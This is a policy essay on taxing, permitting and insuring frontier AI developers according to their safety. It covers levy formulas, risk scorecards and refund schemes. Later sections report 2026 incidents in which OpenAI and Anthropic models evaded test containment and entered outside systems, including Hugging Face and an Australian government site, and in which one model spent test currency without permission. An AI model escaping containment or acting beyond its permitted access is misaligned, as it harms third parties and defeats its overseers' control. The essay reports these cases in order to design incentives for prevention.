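Christoph chose computing power because cloud companies already measure and bill for it. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating. The auction revenue would pay for audits and safety work, especially in countries that cannot afford them.

Christoph concedes that computing power is not itself harm and that regulators would struggle to define a high-stakes run. He also notes that the European Union issued too many carbon permits at first and their price crashed. By his figures, emissions under the scheme have since fallen by about 47%, though permits were not the only cause. The hardest part of the plan is turning evaluators' findings into a multiplier, and he doesn't explain how they would do it.

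Other permit schemes would not reward safety. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues to sell tradeable permits for building computing equipment and robots and share the revenue among citizens. Every buyer would need the same permit for the same machine. The scheme in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would reward developers for using less computing power, whether or not their models were safe.

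### When is a tax on AI workable?

Faivre and Cen argue that a tax meant to change behaviour should apply to something that officials can verify from records, that the taxpayer can reduce, and that is closely connected to the harm. Computing power meets the first two conditions but only partly meets the third. Safety practice is more closely connected to the harm but much harder to verify.

One proposal would address the dangers of very large models with a tax on unusually high profits. Its proponents regard estimates of catastrophic risk as speculative. The tax would raise money from the companies that gain most, but a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one with the same profits.

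Their closest proposal to a risk-rated levy is a tax discount for companies whose AI systems do well on public tests of safety, fairness or privacy. They warn that companies might learn to pass the tests without becoming much safer, so officials would have to keep updating the tests.

A tax that only has to fund oversight needs less precision, so a flat levy would be enough. The American government budgeted up to $10 million in 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates advanced AI models. A levy of $20 million on each of two developers would raise four times as much. Faivre and Cen compare this use of a tax with the fees that tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation. A flat levy could also pay for the inspections that a risk-rated levy would need later.

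### Which proposals reward careful practice?

The table compares the four proposals and the test-based discount.

| Proposal | Who pays, and on what | Who judges the risk | What lowers the bill | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout: training fee | Developers, on the computing power in each large run | Surveyed experts, including developers | Smaller runs, or lower expert estimates of AI risk in general | Safety research and other public AI programmes |
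| Friedman: shared damages | The other frontier developers, after a catastrophe | Government, by formula | Less computing power, smaller models or lower AI revenue | Victims |
| Eyal-Cohen and Arbel: credits and penalties | Developers that fail safety standards, through their taxes | Tax authority, using published standards | Documented safety research, and meeting the standards | Independent safety research and tests |
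| Christoph: permits | Developers, on computing power in high-stakes runs | Independent evaluators | Better safeguards, or smaller runs | Audits and safety work, especially in poorer countries |
| Faivre and Cen: test-based discount | AI companies, on whatever base the law chooses | Public tests | Good test results | Whatever the law chooses |

Christoph's permits would reward developers for their practices, as judged by independent evaluators. The test-based discount would depend on how a model performs in tests, so it might not count other precautions, such as protecting the model from theft. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would reward developers for spending on safety and penalize them for failing to meet standards.

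Trout and Friedman propose charges that would depend mainly on size. A government could change that by multiplying either charge by an evaluator's rating, as Christoph suggests for permits. The average charge would then come from Trout's survey, and evaluators would decide how far each developer's charge differs from it.

### Has any government adopted a risk-rated levy?

None of the American taxes and bills that Faivre and Cen list, up to early July 2026, would charge AI developers according to how safe they are. The list concentrates on the United States, so it could miss proposals in other countries.

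Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would make large AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares, which would go into a public investment fund. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, by legal scholars who had proposed a similar tax, argues that public ownership would also give citizens a voice inside the companies. The government might press for safer practices as a shareholder, but a developer's tax would not depend on its safety record.

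Other American plans also have different aims. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund, paid for by technology companies, to support workers, infrastructure and environmental protection. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax, focusing particularly on data centres' energy use. Virginia's legislature has approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use, apparently the first of its kind in the country. The tax will depend on how much electricity a data centre uses, regardless of how dangerous any AI models trained there are.

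Faivre and Cen think taxes have a better chance in Congress than most AI rules, because the Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes it usually needs. But senators can remove parts of such a bill if their effect on the budget is merely incidental. Congress might therefore be able to pass the levy this way but not the safety inspections needed to set its rates.

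## Could private insurers set the price instead of a government?

If the law required AI developers to buy insurance, private insurers could price some of the harm those developers might cause, but not all of it. As of late 2026, insurers sell far less cover than a catastrophe would require, and liability insurance does not pay for harm that victims cannot trace to the developer.

### What cover can a developer buy?

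AI developers can buy the same policies as other technology companies, such as cyber insurance and general liability insurance, which covers injuries and property damage. Trout thinks these policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. A few insurers sell policies written for AI, but their limits (the most a policy will pay) are low. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million in cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. CSIS, a Washington think tank, puts the highest specialist limits at $25 million to $50 million in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

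OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that sum in one legal settlement. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told reporters that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells that much. He has an interest in overstating demand, but Anthropic has also warned investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning appears in its filing for a stock market listing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

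Insurers are also preparing to remove AI losses from ordinary business policies. Most of these policies neither explicitly include nor exclude such losses, an arrangement the industry calls silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, published optional clauses that exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, clause CG 40 47 removes cover for both physical injury and wrongs such as defamation. The narrower CG 40 48 keeps cover for physical injury.

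By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS reports that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. These figures probably overstate how much cover businesses have lost, because one insurer can file in many states and a filing only gives it the option to exclude AI. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to use its proposed exclusion immediately. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has warned insurers that it will advise clients to go elsewhere if their insurer excludes AI.

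Many cyber insurers, by contrast, now explicitly promise to cover AI losses. But Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a company with $5 million of cyber cover may have only $500,000 of it available for AI claims.

Insurers worry most about one fault producing many claims. Kevin Kalinich of Aon thinks the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at a single company. But many businesses rely on models from a few developers, so a fault in one model could lead to thousands of claims at once.

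### The case for compulsory insurance

An insurer that misjudges a developer's risk loses its own money. It pays the claims if it charges a reckless developer too little, and it may lose a careful developer to a competitor if it charges too much. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, contrasts this with an auditor that the developer chooses and pays, which has a reason to be lenient to keep the client.

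If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of damage, an insurer that covers all of it has an expected cost of $5 million a year. If the insurer wrongly believes the chance is 0.2%, it will allow only $1 million a year for claims. It therefore gains from estimating the risk accurately, and it can also require the developer to fix safety problems during the policy.

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points to successes in other industries. Fire insurers backed the electrical testing laboratory, founded in 1894, that became Underwriters Laboratories. American car insurers fund an institute that rates car safety. But fires and crashes are common, so an insurer soon learns when it has charged too little. An insurer that covered only rare catastrophes could undercharge for decades while its prices seemed adequate.

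Developers are unlikely to buy enough cover by choice, because a company that could never pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one. Weil would therefore have the government set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay. He argues that officials would not need to know which models are safe. To choose a sensible minimum, though, they would still need some idea of how much damage a developer could do.

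### Three designs for compulsory cover

*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes a three-layer scheme. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would back reinsurance for the rarest and largest losses. Under the American nuclear scheme, reactor owners share the cost of a very large accident, whereas the AI scheme would leave that cost largely with the public. Developers would therefore have less reason to care about a rival's safety, unless the government charged them for its backing, as it would under Trout's training fee.

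The government could also give insurers information that no private evaluator could produce. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which favours a similar public backstop, suggests that officials share summary scores from classified tests of whether models could help people build weapons or attack computer systems.

Weil would limit compulsory cover to losses that private insurers could pay. Policies would last a year and cover the developer as a whole, and a new frontier training run would trigger a fresh assessment. Insurers would charge more for models that were hard to evaluate, which would reward developers for being open. Weil concedes that premiums would not reflect the most extreme catastrophes, because the insurer would go bankrupt before paying for them. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. He suggests covering losses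 above the insurable limit through loss-sharing among developers, as Friedman proposes, and a government backstop. He would also let courts award punitive damages (damages beyond the harm done) after near misses.

Trout would instead require only the few most advanced developers to buy cover, and only for named catastrophes. Each policy would have a limit of at least about $2 billion and could not exclude attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. He argues that a broader requirement with limits of around $100 million would do little good, because insurers would sell cover for everyday faults, wait for claims data and exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed.

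| | *Reinsuring AI* | Weil | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | The few developers at the very frontier |
| What it covers | Developers' liability | Harm that private insurers can afford to pay for | Named catastrophes |
| Who provides it | Private insurers and an industry pool | Competing private insurers | A mutual or a compulsory pool |
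| Who pays for the largest losses | Federally backed reinsurance | Other developers and the government | The insurer up to about $2 billion or more, with any backstop separate |

Trout bases his prices on conversations with insurers, who suggested that a few large companies might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. At that price, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million, a small fraction of his $20 billion ceiling for commercial insurance of any kind.

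These prices are very high compared with nuclear insurance, where the average American site with one reactor pays about 0.2% of its limit. Unless insurers expect a total loss every ten to seventeen years, much of the AI price must cover their uncertainty, expenses and profit. If they charged the same rates for $2 billion of cover, a developer would pay $120 million to $200 million a year. A 25% discount for good practice would save it $30 million to $50 million, far more than a nuclear operator can save.

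Because no ordinary insurer would sell $2 billion of cover, Trout wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer they would own themselves. The mutual would return surplus premiums to its members and could borrow engineers from them. If developers refused to form one, the government could force insurers to offer cover jointly through a compulsory pool. Trout expects the pool to charge more and do less to prevent accidents, because insurers rather than developers would own it.

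A new mutual would also need money before it could pay a large claim. If five developers each paid $160 million a year, the mutual would take two and a half years to collect enough for one full $2 billion payout. Until then, its members would have to contribute capital, promise to pay more after a disaster, or find a reinsurer willing to take the risk.

Weil relies on competition between insurers to keep prices accurate, but Trout fears that competing insurers would undercharge to win customers and do too little to prevent accidents. He draws on the insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who point out that when one insurer pays to make a client safer, a competitor can win that client with a lower premium. Trout also cites evidence that monopoly insurers spend more on prevention than competing ones do. A single mutual would have that advantage, but a developer that thought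 its premium unfair could not switch to another insurer.

### Would insurers reward careful developers?

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurers have a poor record of rewarding careful clients. Insurers usually assess a client with a long questionnaire, which may show that the client encrypts its data but not whether it does so properly. They therefore base most premiums on the client's revenue or industry. A company that spends more on security often pays no less for insurance, so it has little financial reason to improve its security.

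Schwarcz and Wolff explain why insurers have found it hard to do better. Companies had no duty to report many kinds of attack, so insurers lacked data on how often those attacks happened. Clients and brokers resisted intrusive inspections, and insurers that insisted on them could lose business. After an attack, lawyers supplied by the insurer sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had failed, because victims might use that information in court. Insurers therefore lost evidence that could have prevented other attacks.

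They expect AI insurers to face similar problems. There are few records of AI accidents and little agreement on which safeguards work, and most insurers don't employ people who can inspect the models. But the comparison fits the largest developers less well. Cyber insurers serve many clients, and a thorough inspection costs too much for a small policy. A mutual with five members and $2 billion at stake on each could afford to send engineers. Trout reports that insurers already pay disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million.

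In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) answers the critics in two ways. First, insurers can require precautions even if they cannot price them. Cyber insurers now insist that clients protect accounts with more than a password, and many scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. Second, even crude prices restrain activity. A premium based on size rises as a developer expands, so the developer has to pay now for some of the damage it might cause later.

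That second argument is sound, but it weakens much of the case for private insurers. A premium based only on size gives developers no more reason to be careful than a flat levy does, and a government could charge a flat levy on computing power without insurers. Private insurers would add something only if they inspected developers or made cover conditional on safeguards.

Trout also argues that cyber insurers have priced their risks fairly well in total. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost them about $3 billion, yet claims came to only 32.4% of premiums across the industry. But by his own account, a figure below 40% suggests that insurers are charging too much. Insurers also kept their losses down by limiting or excluding catastrophes, which are the risks he wants AI insurers to cover.

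Insurers have done worse with disasters they had not considered. Before September 2001, most American commercial policies included terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many withdrew terrorism cover or raised its price steeply. Insurers also lost heavily on business interruption policies during the COVID-19 pandemic, while life insurers, who had planned for epidemics, coped fairly well. Trout infers that insurers can price a disaster once they have thought of it, so he would make AI insurers search systematically for new threats. Governments did not foresee these events any better, so a government setting a levy would need to do the same.

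### Why a developer should not insure itself

Large companies often own a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its parent company. Alphabet and Microsoft already have such subsidiaries, so they could meet a legal requirement to carry insurance without involving an outside insurer.

Suppose a developer pays its captive, an insurer owned by the same group, $150 million a year for $2 billion of cover. The money stays within the group, so shareholders are no worse off if the captive raises the premium because of poor safety. The parent can also overrule the captive's managers if they object to a dangerous project. After an accident, the group pays for the damage itself, as it would without insurance.

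A developer that insures through its own captive still bears its losses, so the arrangement does not create moral hazard. But it leaves the developer's incentives unchanged, including the pressure to race its rivals. Trout would therefore bar pure captives from meeting the requirement and insist on insurers with a high rating for financial strength. If the law allowed captives, the largest companies would insure themselves and smaller developers might find no cover at all.

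A mutual avoids the problem because no single member controls it and one member's accident costs the others money. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes a role for captives and mutual pools that cover ordinary losses and buy outside protection against larger ones. A reinsurer would then have its own money at risk and a reason to inspect, though only for the part of the loss it covered.

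### Could investors take the risk instead?

Developers could also pass the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes how this could work. The developer would set up a separate company to sell the bonds and hold the buyers' money in safe assets, and would pay the buyers interest every year. If a defined disaster happened, the company would use the money to pay for the damage, and the buyers would lose some or all of their investment.

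The money would be available before the disaster, so no bankruptcy could leave that part of the bill unpaid. But the interest would be high. AI Frontiers guesses that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year, and assumes they would demand 10% to 14% in interest. At 12%, a developer would pay $48 million a year for $400 million of protection, of which only $8 million would cover the expected loss.

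If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million in total. That is less than the $2 billion of cover that Trout would require from a single developer.

The proposal would reward care by adding a surcharge to the interest, based on an independent index of each developer's safety. Investors would therefore still depend on someone to inspect and rate the developers. They would also need a clear rule for when the bonds pay out. Relying on court judgments would be accurate but slow. Relying on a measurable event, such as an AI system seizing computing resources without permission, would release money quickly, but it is hard to list in advance every event that ought to count. A rule based on losses across the whole industry would avoid disputes about blame, but a careful developer might lose its protection because of a rival's accident.

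An AI disaster could also cause technology shares to fall at the same time as bondholders lost their money, whereas a hurricane has little effect on the stock market. Investors who already own many technology shares may therefore demand even more interest.

### Where a levy can do what insurance cannot

Insurance gives a weak incentive to prevent harm far above the policy's limit. Suppose a developer has $2 billion of cover and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. A precaution that halved the chance would reduce expected harm by $50 million a year, but it would reduce the insurer's expected payout by only $1 million. The insurer would have little reason to cut the annual premium by much more than $1 million, whereas a risk-rated levy could in principle fall by up to $50 million.

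Weil's partial answer is that many precautions against smaller losses, such as preventing the theft of models and containing them during tests, also reduce the risk of catastrophe. His main example is the failures that let OpenAI's agents break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Insurers would reward those precautions even if they considered only the smaller losses. But they would give little credit for a precaution that helps only against catastrophes, such as stopping a model from explaining how to make a biological weapon.

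A levy can also cover harm that nobody can trace. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if a criminal uses an AI model to find a weakness in a company's software, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The victim then cannot sue the developer, so the developer's liability insurer pays nothing and has no reason to charge for the risk. Trout accepts that insurance works poorly when harm is spread thinly over many people, appears decades later or has no clear cause. A government can charge a levy in advance without proving who caused which loss, although it still has to estimate the total.

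If the levy also paid for compensation, it could make developers less careful. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, for example, is funded mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. Trout expects funds of this kind to produce the worst moral hazard, because the tax does not depend on how carefully a company handles its oil. An AI levy could avoid this by varying with risk and leaving developers liable for the damage they cause.

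Officials setting the levy would not lose money if they misjudged a developer's risk. They could partly make up for that weaker incentive by using the risk assessments that Weil wants insurers to disclose. Those assessments should be most reliable for losses within the policy's limit. For catastrophes with losses far above the limit, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, so the government would need its own evidence.

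## How could an AI developer's levy be calculated?

A government could calculate a developer's levy by multiplying three numbers:

*levy = levy base × standard rate × risk multiplier*

The table shows how the levy is calculated for three invented developers. The standard rate is 0.5% of yearly revenue, and the multiplier runs from 0.6 for the best rating to 1.5 for the worst.

| | Large developer | Middle developer | Small developer |
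|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $60 billion | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Standard charge | $300 million | $50 million | $2.5 million |
| Levy with the best rating | $180 million | $30 million | $1.5 million |
| Levy with the worst rating | $450 million | $75 million | $3.75 million |
| Gap between best and worst | $270 million | $45 million | $2.25 million |

The gap is the most a developer could save by improving its rating, so it limits how much spending the levy could encourage. If a team to monitor AI agents costs $10 million a year, the savings could cover the full cost for the large and middle developers, but less than a quarter of it for the small one. Small developers might therefore need different terms, such as the fixed sums that small European banks paid.

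*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) contains a much steeper version of the formula, *T = R × M*, where *R* is the revenue from an AI system and *M* is a score from 0 to 1 for how far the system departs from what humanity wants. A developer would pay nothing for a perfectly aligned system and lose all the revenue from a completely misaligned one. This creates a strong incentive for alignment but makes scoring errors expensive. An error of 0.01 in *M* would cost a developer with $60 billion of revenue $600 million. An equivalent error, one hundredth of the range between best and worst, would cost it $2.7 million in the example above.

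### What should the charge apply to?

| Base | What it tracks | What it misses | How a developer could shrink it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | How much customers use and value the products | Models for internal use, and developers with little to sell yet | Credit AI income to other products or foreign subsidiaries |
| Computing power | The scale of training and use | Gains in efficiency | Train abroad, or stay just under a threshold |
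| Development spending | The effort that goes into new models | Developers that copy other companies' models cheaply | Buy computing power from an affiliate at a low price |
| Deployment | How much text, code or other output the models produce for customers | Training and internal testing | Under-report use |

Revenue is the easiest total to check, because auditors already examine company accounts. AI revenue is harder to separate out when a company builds AI into its search engine or office software. Faivre and Cen suggest using companies' own marketing to identify AI products. A firm that advertises a product as AI would struggle to deny it to the tax office, and the rule would also discourage exaggerated advertising.

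Computing power becomes a worse measure as developers learn to get the same results with fewer calculations. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, give the example of a model that writes the code for a website. If its developer halves the calculations needed, a tax on calculations also halves, although the output is the same. A dangerous ability could likewise come to need fewer calculations. Trout's "effective compute" would correct for this, but officials would have to keep estimating how much efficiency had improved.

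Irwin and colleagues prefer to tax tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, when a company sells them. Their tax is meant to replace revenue lost when AI displaces workers, but a safety levy could use the same base. Token counts are easy to manipulate because the same sentence produces different numbers of tokens in different models and languages, and some models generate hidden tokens while they reason. Under the proposal, cloud companies would have to check developers' reports against the cloud companies' logs. If that failed, the developer would pay an average rate for its type of model, and as a last resort auditors would examine the model itself. Irwin and colleagues concede that only these audits would work today. Companies that run models on their own machines would escape the cloud companies' checks.

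Revenue and tokens sold are also poor measures of what a developer does before it sells anything. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. A charge per token sold would not have covered that model. A charge on total revenue would still have applied to OpenAI, but a developer with dangerous models and no customers would owe nothing.

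A levy on development spending would cover that developer, but it would also tax safety research and favour companies that make their own chips over those that pay market prices for the same computing power. One compromise is to base the levy on revenue or development spending, whichever is larger. If the small developer in the example spent $3 billion a year on development, its standard charge would rise from $2.5 million to $15 million. The gap between its charges at the best and worst ratings would rise from $2.25 million to $13.5 million, which is enough to pay for the monitoring team.

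### Turning a rating into a multiplier

The multiplier could combine audit findings on a developer's practices with its incident record. In the invented scorecard below, each score runs from 0 (safest) to 100 (most dangerous).

| What the assessor scores | Weight | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing and monitoring models during training and tests | 25% | 60 | 15 |
| Protecting models from theft | 20% | 30 | 6 |
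| Testing for dangerous abilities | 20% | 40 | 8 |
| Safeguards against misuse by customers | 20% | 30 | 6 |
| Incidents in the past three years | 15% | 40 | 6 |
| Total | 100% | | 41 |

*multiplier = 0.6 + 0.9 × total points ÷ 100*

With 41 points the multiplier is 0.97, and the large developer owes about $291 million. Each point adds $2.7 million a year to that developer's levy, $450,000 to the middle one's and $22,500 to the small one's. The large developer would save $27 million a year by lowering its containment score from 60 to 20, and $16 million by having no incidents on its record.

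Practice has 85% of the weight here because incident counts, like a small employer's claims, depend heavily on chance. A developer with three incidents in a year could plausibly have an underlying average between 0.6 and 9 a year. A record of small incidents is also a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe.

Scoring a developer's practices requires evidence from inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside auditors with secure access to non-public information, because developers would otherwise be "grading their own homework".

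### How much should a precaution save?

Ideally, a precaution would cut the levy by as much as it cuts the expected harm. If a developer has a 0.2% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, the expected harm is $100 million a year. A measure that halves the chance should therefore cut the developer's levy by $50 million a year.

Suppose the large developer halves the chance by improving its containment score from 60 to 20. Under the scorecard above, it saves only $27 million. To raise this to $50 million, the government could increase the weight on containment from 25% to about 46%, or the standard rate from 0.5% to about 0.93%. The middle developer could save at most $45 million under the original rate, whatever the weights. If its models are as dangerous as the large developer's, a charge based on revenue gives it too little reason to be careful.

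Any error in the estimated probability carries straight through to the discount:

| Estimated yearly chance of $50 billion of damage | Expected harm per year | Discount for halving the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $10 million | $5 million |
| 0.2% | $100 million | $50 million |
| 2% | $1 billion | $500 million |

Suppose the true chance is 0.2%. If the government estimates 0.02%, the developer will refuse a $20 million precaution that would prevent $50 million of harm. If the government estimates 2%, the developer will accept a $300 million precaution to prevent the same harm. Errors in the estimated damage multiply errors in the probability, so if both estimates are three times too high, the discount is nine times too high.

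Errors this large are quite possible. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5%, while Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts it above 50%. These figures show how widely informed people disagree, though they don't describe a yearly chance of $50 billion of damage.

A bad estimate is much less likely to lead to the wrong decision when the precaution is cheap. The developer will adopt the $20 million precaution as long as the government's estimate is above 0.08%, so the estimate could be less than half the true figure and still lead to the right decision. An estimate ten times too high would lead to the same decision, although the developer's discount would be far too generous. A new levy should therefore start with precautions that are cheap compared with any plausible estimate of the harm they prevent.

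### What would a rating have counted in 2026?

Several incidents in 2026 show how a rating based on reported incidents would have worked. In July, according to OpenAI, its models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests, and then entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests.

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, the first in April. Two of the three victims had not noticed, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

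A rating calculated on 1 July from publicly reported incidents would have missed two things that had already happened. Claude had entered an outside system, and the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the incident, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

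An inspection of practice could have done better, because an auditor could have tested whether the test environments were cut off from the internet and whether anyone read the logs and acted on them. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* says Anthropic began its search on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. An auditor who asked for the same search in May would probably have found the April case within days. But this is easier to see in hindsight, since Anthropic itself did not look until OpenAI's disclosure.

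Early counts were also too low. On 30 July, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the OpenAI agent had entered four more outside services. In October, OpenAI disclosed seven further cases of models acting against its intentions (*OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission*, The Hacker News, 2026).

Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security, lists 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that companies took a median of 70 days from the first harmful action to disclose them. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and only 12% gave the exact model and version. If a government calculated a year's levy using only incidents disclosed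 by 31 December, it would miss about half of those that began in late October. The true delay is probably longer, because the list leaves out incidents that nobody has disclosed. The government should therefore be able to recalculate an old bill when an incident comes to light, so that a developer cannot save money by delaying disclosure.

Developers can also limit what outsiders see. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, to analyse the Hugging Face case, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). They therefore could not judge how OpenAI had handled the warnings in May and June. An assessor for a levy would need the power to choose the period under review.

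A rate is fairer than a raw count, because a developer that runs more tests has more chances for something to go wrong. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six affected, or about one in 23,500. But a developer could lower its rate by running thousands of trivial tests, so comparing two developers would require both to count the same kind of run.

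### How much should a near miss count?

Most of these cases would barely affect a rating that counted only damage. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026), one OpenAI agent got past the controls on an Australian government website for health insurance statistics and opened non-public files, but nobody found patient records among them. Another OpenAI model spent somebody else's test ETH, a practice currency for software developers that has no market value.

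Near misses deserve more weight than their damage suggests, because they show that a control has failed. If one break-in in 1,000 led to a $50 billion disaster, each break-in would carry an expected harm of $50 million, even if it did only a few thousand dollars of damage. Nobody knows the real ratio, a problem Trout raises against Weil's idea of punitive damages for near misses. He thinks it may be hard to find events that reliably predict the largest disasters, and that courts' estimates would be improvised and inconsistent. A published scale would make the charges consistent but would still rest on a guess about the ratio.

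The OECD's public monitor of AI events distinguishes incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly cause it. Its entry on the Anthropic case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), emphasises that the systems' malfunction led directly to unauthorised access. A levy would need finer distinctions, so the invented scale below is based on how far the model got and how the developer behaved. The last column applies the earlier scorecard to the large developer.

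| Event | Points on the incident score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One control failed, but another stopped the model inside the developer's own systems | 0 | nothing |
| The model entered an outside system, and the developer found this itself and told the victim | 15 | $6 million |
| The same, but the developer had missed or ignored earlier warnings | 40 | $16 million |
| The model caused serious damage outside | 100 | $41 million |

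Developers pay nothing on this scale for reporting a contained failure, because a charge would discourage reporting. Those that find and report their own break-ins also pay less than those that ignore warnings.

A developer's score would still depend on how the assessor counted incidents. On the public evidence, Anthropic's three cases would get 15 points each, or 45 in total, while OpenAI's Hugging Face case would get 40. OpenAI would therefore have the lower score if the assessor treated its July break-ins as one event. If the assessor counted Hugging Face and the four other services separately, OpenAI would reach the maximum of 100. The law would have to define a single incident before anyone knew which developer the definition would favour.

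### Returning the money to the best-rated developers

A government could also return all the revenue to the developers, so that those with better-than-average ratings make a profit at the others' expense. Since 1992, Sweden has charged large power stations, factories and waste incinerators for the nitrogen oxides they emit, and returned the money to them according to how much useful energy each one produces. As the OECD's *The Swedish Tax on Nitrogen Oxide Emissions* explains, the plants with the lowest emissions for their output receive more than they pay.

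According to a translation published by the Swedish environmental agency Naturvårdsverket, the law sets the charge at 50 kronor per kilogram for units that produce at least 25 gigawatt-hours a year. Suppose two plants each produce 100 gigawatt-hours, and one emits 20 tonnes while the other emits 40. The first pays 1 million kronor and the second pays 2 million. Each gets back 1.5 million, so the cleaner plant gains 500,000 kronor and the dirtier one loses the same amount.

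Sweden applied its NOx charge only to large plants because monitoring was expensive, and refunded the money so that those plants would not lose business to smaller ones. The OECD's *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge* judges the charge very effective at reducing emissions per unit of energy. The refund also weakens opposition from the companies that pay, so a government can set a higher charge, according to a study co-written by the economist Höglund Isaksson.

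For AI developers, the refund could follow revenue. Each developer would then owe:

*net levy = base × standard rate × (own multiplier − average multiplier)*

The average multiplier weights each developer by its share of the total base. If the large developer in the example has the worst rating and the other two have the best, the average is 1.37.

| | Large developer (1.5) | Middle developer (0.6) | Small developer (0.6) |
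|---|---|---|---|
| Levy before the refund | $450 million | $30 million | $1.5 million |
| Refund | $409.8 million | $68.3 million | $3.4 million |
| Result | pays $40.2 million | gains $38.3 million | gains $1.9 million |

The refund removes most of the large developer's financial reason to improve. If it earned the best rating, its levy would fall by $270 million but its refund would fall by $230 million, leaving it only $40 million better off. This is because it has 85% of the industry's revenue and therefore gets back 85% of whatever it pays. Höglund Isaksson's study finds that a refunded charge works essentially like a tax "as long as there are many producers". Sweden's large boilers meet that condition, but frontier AI developers don't, because there are only a handful of them.

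The government could instead compare each developer with the average of its rivals. The large developer would then save the full $270 million by improving, but the payments would no longer balance. In the example above, the government would keep $223 million. If the large developer had the best rating and the other two had the worst, the government would have to cover a $223 million shortfall from other funds.

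Refunds also make the levy depend only on how developers' risk ratings compare. If all three developers had the worst rating, each would get back what it paid. A developer of average risk would owe nothing overall, however many models it trained, so the levy would reward care without discouraging developers from training more models. The levy would also leave no money for the auditors.

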